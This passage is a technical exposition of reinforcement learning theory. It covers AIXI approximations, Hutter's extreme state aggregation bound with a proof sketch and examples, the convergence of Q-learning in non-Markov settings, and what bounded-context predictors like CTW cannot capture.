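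DynamicHedgeAIXI omits part of AIXI's planning. For each action, it averages the models' estimates of future reward, each calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow that model's policy from the next step on. The agent therefore acts as if it were about to learn which model is right.

In the earlier example, left gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments, while right gives 0 in A and 1 in B. A has weight 0.8 and B has weight 0.2. If each model's policy is optimal for that model and ten steps remain, the agent values left at $0.6+9\times0.68=6.72$ and right at $0.2+9\times0.68=6.32$. It therefore goes left at every step, learns nothing about which environment it is in, and gets a total reward of 6.0. AIXI would go right first and expect a total of 6.32.

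In 2026, Kim and Lee introduced AIQI-CTW, a computable version of the model-free agent AIQI. It uses CTW to predict its own future reward, so unlike MC-AIXI-CTW, it doesn't have to simulate future percepts. Its contexts are still bounded, at the same depth as in MC-AIXI-CTW.

### Extreme state aggregation

The maps so far aim to produce states that are at least approximately Markov. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that the states need not be even approximately Markov if histories in the same state have nearly the same optimal values.

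Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the highest expected discounted reward after history $h$ and action $a$. Suppose that for any two histories $h$ and $\tilde h$ in the same state, and for every action,

$$|Q^*(h,a)-Q^*(\tilde h,a)|\le\varepsilon.$$

Now build an ordinary MDP on the states by averaging the transition probabilities over the histories in each state. Any weights will do for the average. The theorem says that the optimal policy of this MDP, applied to the original environment, loses at most

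$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For the proof, let $q^*(s,a)$ be the optimal values in the MDP, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^*(h,a)$ over all actions $a$ and all histories $h$ with state $s$. An error of $\delta$ in the value of the next state changes the current value by at most $\gamma\delta$, and averaging over the histories adds at most $\varepsilon$. So $\delta\le\gamma\delta+\varepsilon$, which gives $\delta\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that relies on $q^*$ can overrate one action and underrate another by this amount, so each choice loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Summing the discounted losses over all future steps gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

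One of Hutter's examples merges two situations into one state. The process leaves this state half the time from the first situation and always from the second, so the merged state is not Markov. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward is 0.24 in the first situation and 0 in the second, which exactly offsets the difference in later rewards. Both situations have a value of 4.74, so merging them does no harm.

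Merging histories that merely have the same best action can fail. Suppose an agent cares only about the next reward, and there are two situations, bad and good. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/6 in the bad situation and 1 in the good one, and it always leads to the bad one. Action $\beta$ gives 0 in the bad situation and 1/2 in the good one, and it leads to each situation half the time. The agent should always choose $\alpha$. But if we merge the two situations and measure each action by the long-run average reward from always choosing it, $\alpha$ gets 1/6 and $\beta$ gets 1/4, because an agent that always chooses $\beta$ is in the good situation more often. The best action in the merged MDP is then $\beta$, even though $\alpha$ gives a higher reward in both situations.

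The theorem also limits how many states are needed. Round $Q^*(h,a)$ down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$ for each action, and put two histories in the same state if all their rounded values agree. For a permitted loss of $\varepsilon'$ and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the number of states is at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal A|}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, two actions and a permitted loss of 1, which is 10% of the highest possible value, the bound is 9 million. It holds for every environment, regardless of the number of observations or how far back the dependence goes. But it grows exponentially with the number of actions, and for ten actions it is about $6\times10^{34}$.

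Hutter asks whether histories can share a state if they have the same best action and nearly the same optimal value $V^*$. If so, the number of states would grow only in proportion to the number of actions. They can if the values are exactly equal. If the values are only approximately equal, he proves that the MDP's values are still accurate, but leaves open whether its policy is nearly optimal.

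The construction uses $Q^*$, but an agent that knew $Q^*$ would not need states. Hutter responds that the theorem shows what a learner should look for in a large class of maps. The learner can estimate the MDP by counting, even when the states are not Markov, as long as the frequencies converge and it keeps trying every action in every state. It must then compare maps, because even a useless map gives an MDP whose Bellman equation has an exact solution. If a finer map gives different values to histories that a coarser map merges, the coarser map may be discarding important information.

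### Q-learning without Markov states

Q-learning estimates the value of each action directly, without estimating transition probabilities. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates a table entry by a small step $\alpha$:

$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')-q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

The standard convergence proof assumes an MDP. Hutter suggested in 2014 that the algorithm should often work without one, and Sultan Majeed and Hutter later proved that it converges to the optimal values if histories in the same state have exactly the same $Q^*$. The condition is also necessary, since one table entry can't equal two different values.

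The condition is sufficient because the updates reduce the error on average, whichever histories the agent visits. If the largest error in the table is $e$, then from any history in state $s$, the expected value of $r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')$ is within $\gamma e$ of the correct value. As in an MDP, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), includes a non-Markov example in which Q-learning converges.

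*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves that Q-learning converges for ergodic processes, whose long-run averages approach fixed values. The limit may not be optimal. On the machine that pays 1 only if the player switches arms, a learner with a single state, $\gamma=0.9$ and random play converges to a value of 5 for both arms, although always switching is worth 10. If the learner instead plays left 90% of the time, the values converge to 8.2 for left and 9 for right. The result depends on how the agent behaved while learning, and neither table shows that switching is better.

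For POMDPs, the same paper cites an earlier result that Q-learning with a finite window of recent observations is close to optimal under *filter stability*. Filter stability roughly means that the agent's belief about the hidden state gradually stops depending on its initial belief, so recent observations are almost as informative as the whole history.

### What a bounded context can't capture

For any fixed window, some simple rule needs more memory. Suppose a sequence repeats 200 zeros followed by a 1. A context tree that reads the last 96 bits makes the same prediction after the 97th zero as after the 200th. Whenever those bits are all zeros, the best it can do is predict a 1 with probability 1/105, which loses about 8 bits per repetition. Over a million symbols it loses about 40,000 bits, while M loses at most the length of a short program. A depth of 200 would be enough for this sequence,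 but runs of 300 zeros would cause the same problem.

For other rules, no fixed window is long enough. Suppose a door opens only if the agent has pressed a lever an even number of times, and nothing else reveals the count. The agent may have pressed the lever before the window began, so the window may not show whether the count is even. A map that keeps track of this needs only two states. Φ-AIXI-CTW could learn the rule if its set of questions included whether the count is even, and DynamicHedgeAIXI could learn it if an operator supplied a suitable model.

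No fixed finite memory that updates one symbol at a time can predict every symbol of a sequence with a 1 at exactly the prime-numbered positions, because such a memory would eventually cycle through the same states, and the primes don't repeat periodically. A map from histories to two states, "the next position is prime" and "it is not", still predicts every symbol. This example also shows a limitation of the bound from extreme aggregation, which restricts the number of states but not how hard it is to compute a history's state. For some environments, no program can compute the map that the theorem uses.

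A short program can express each of the three rules, so M includes them all with a fixed overhead in bits. By dominance, M also loses at most a constant number of bits more than CTW on any sequence. CTW has no such bound relative to M, and the exceptions are not limited to rules with long memory, because the diagonal argument applies to CTW as it does to any computable predictor.
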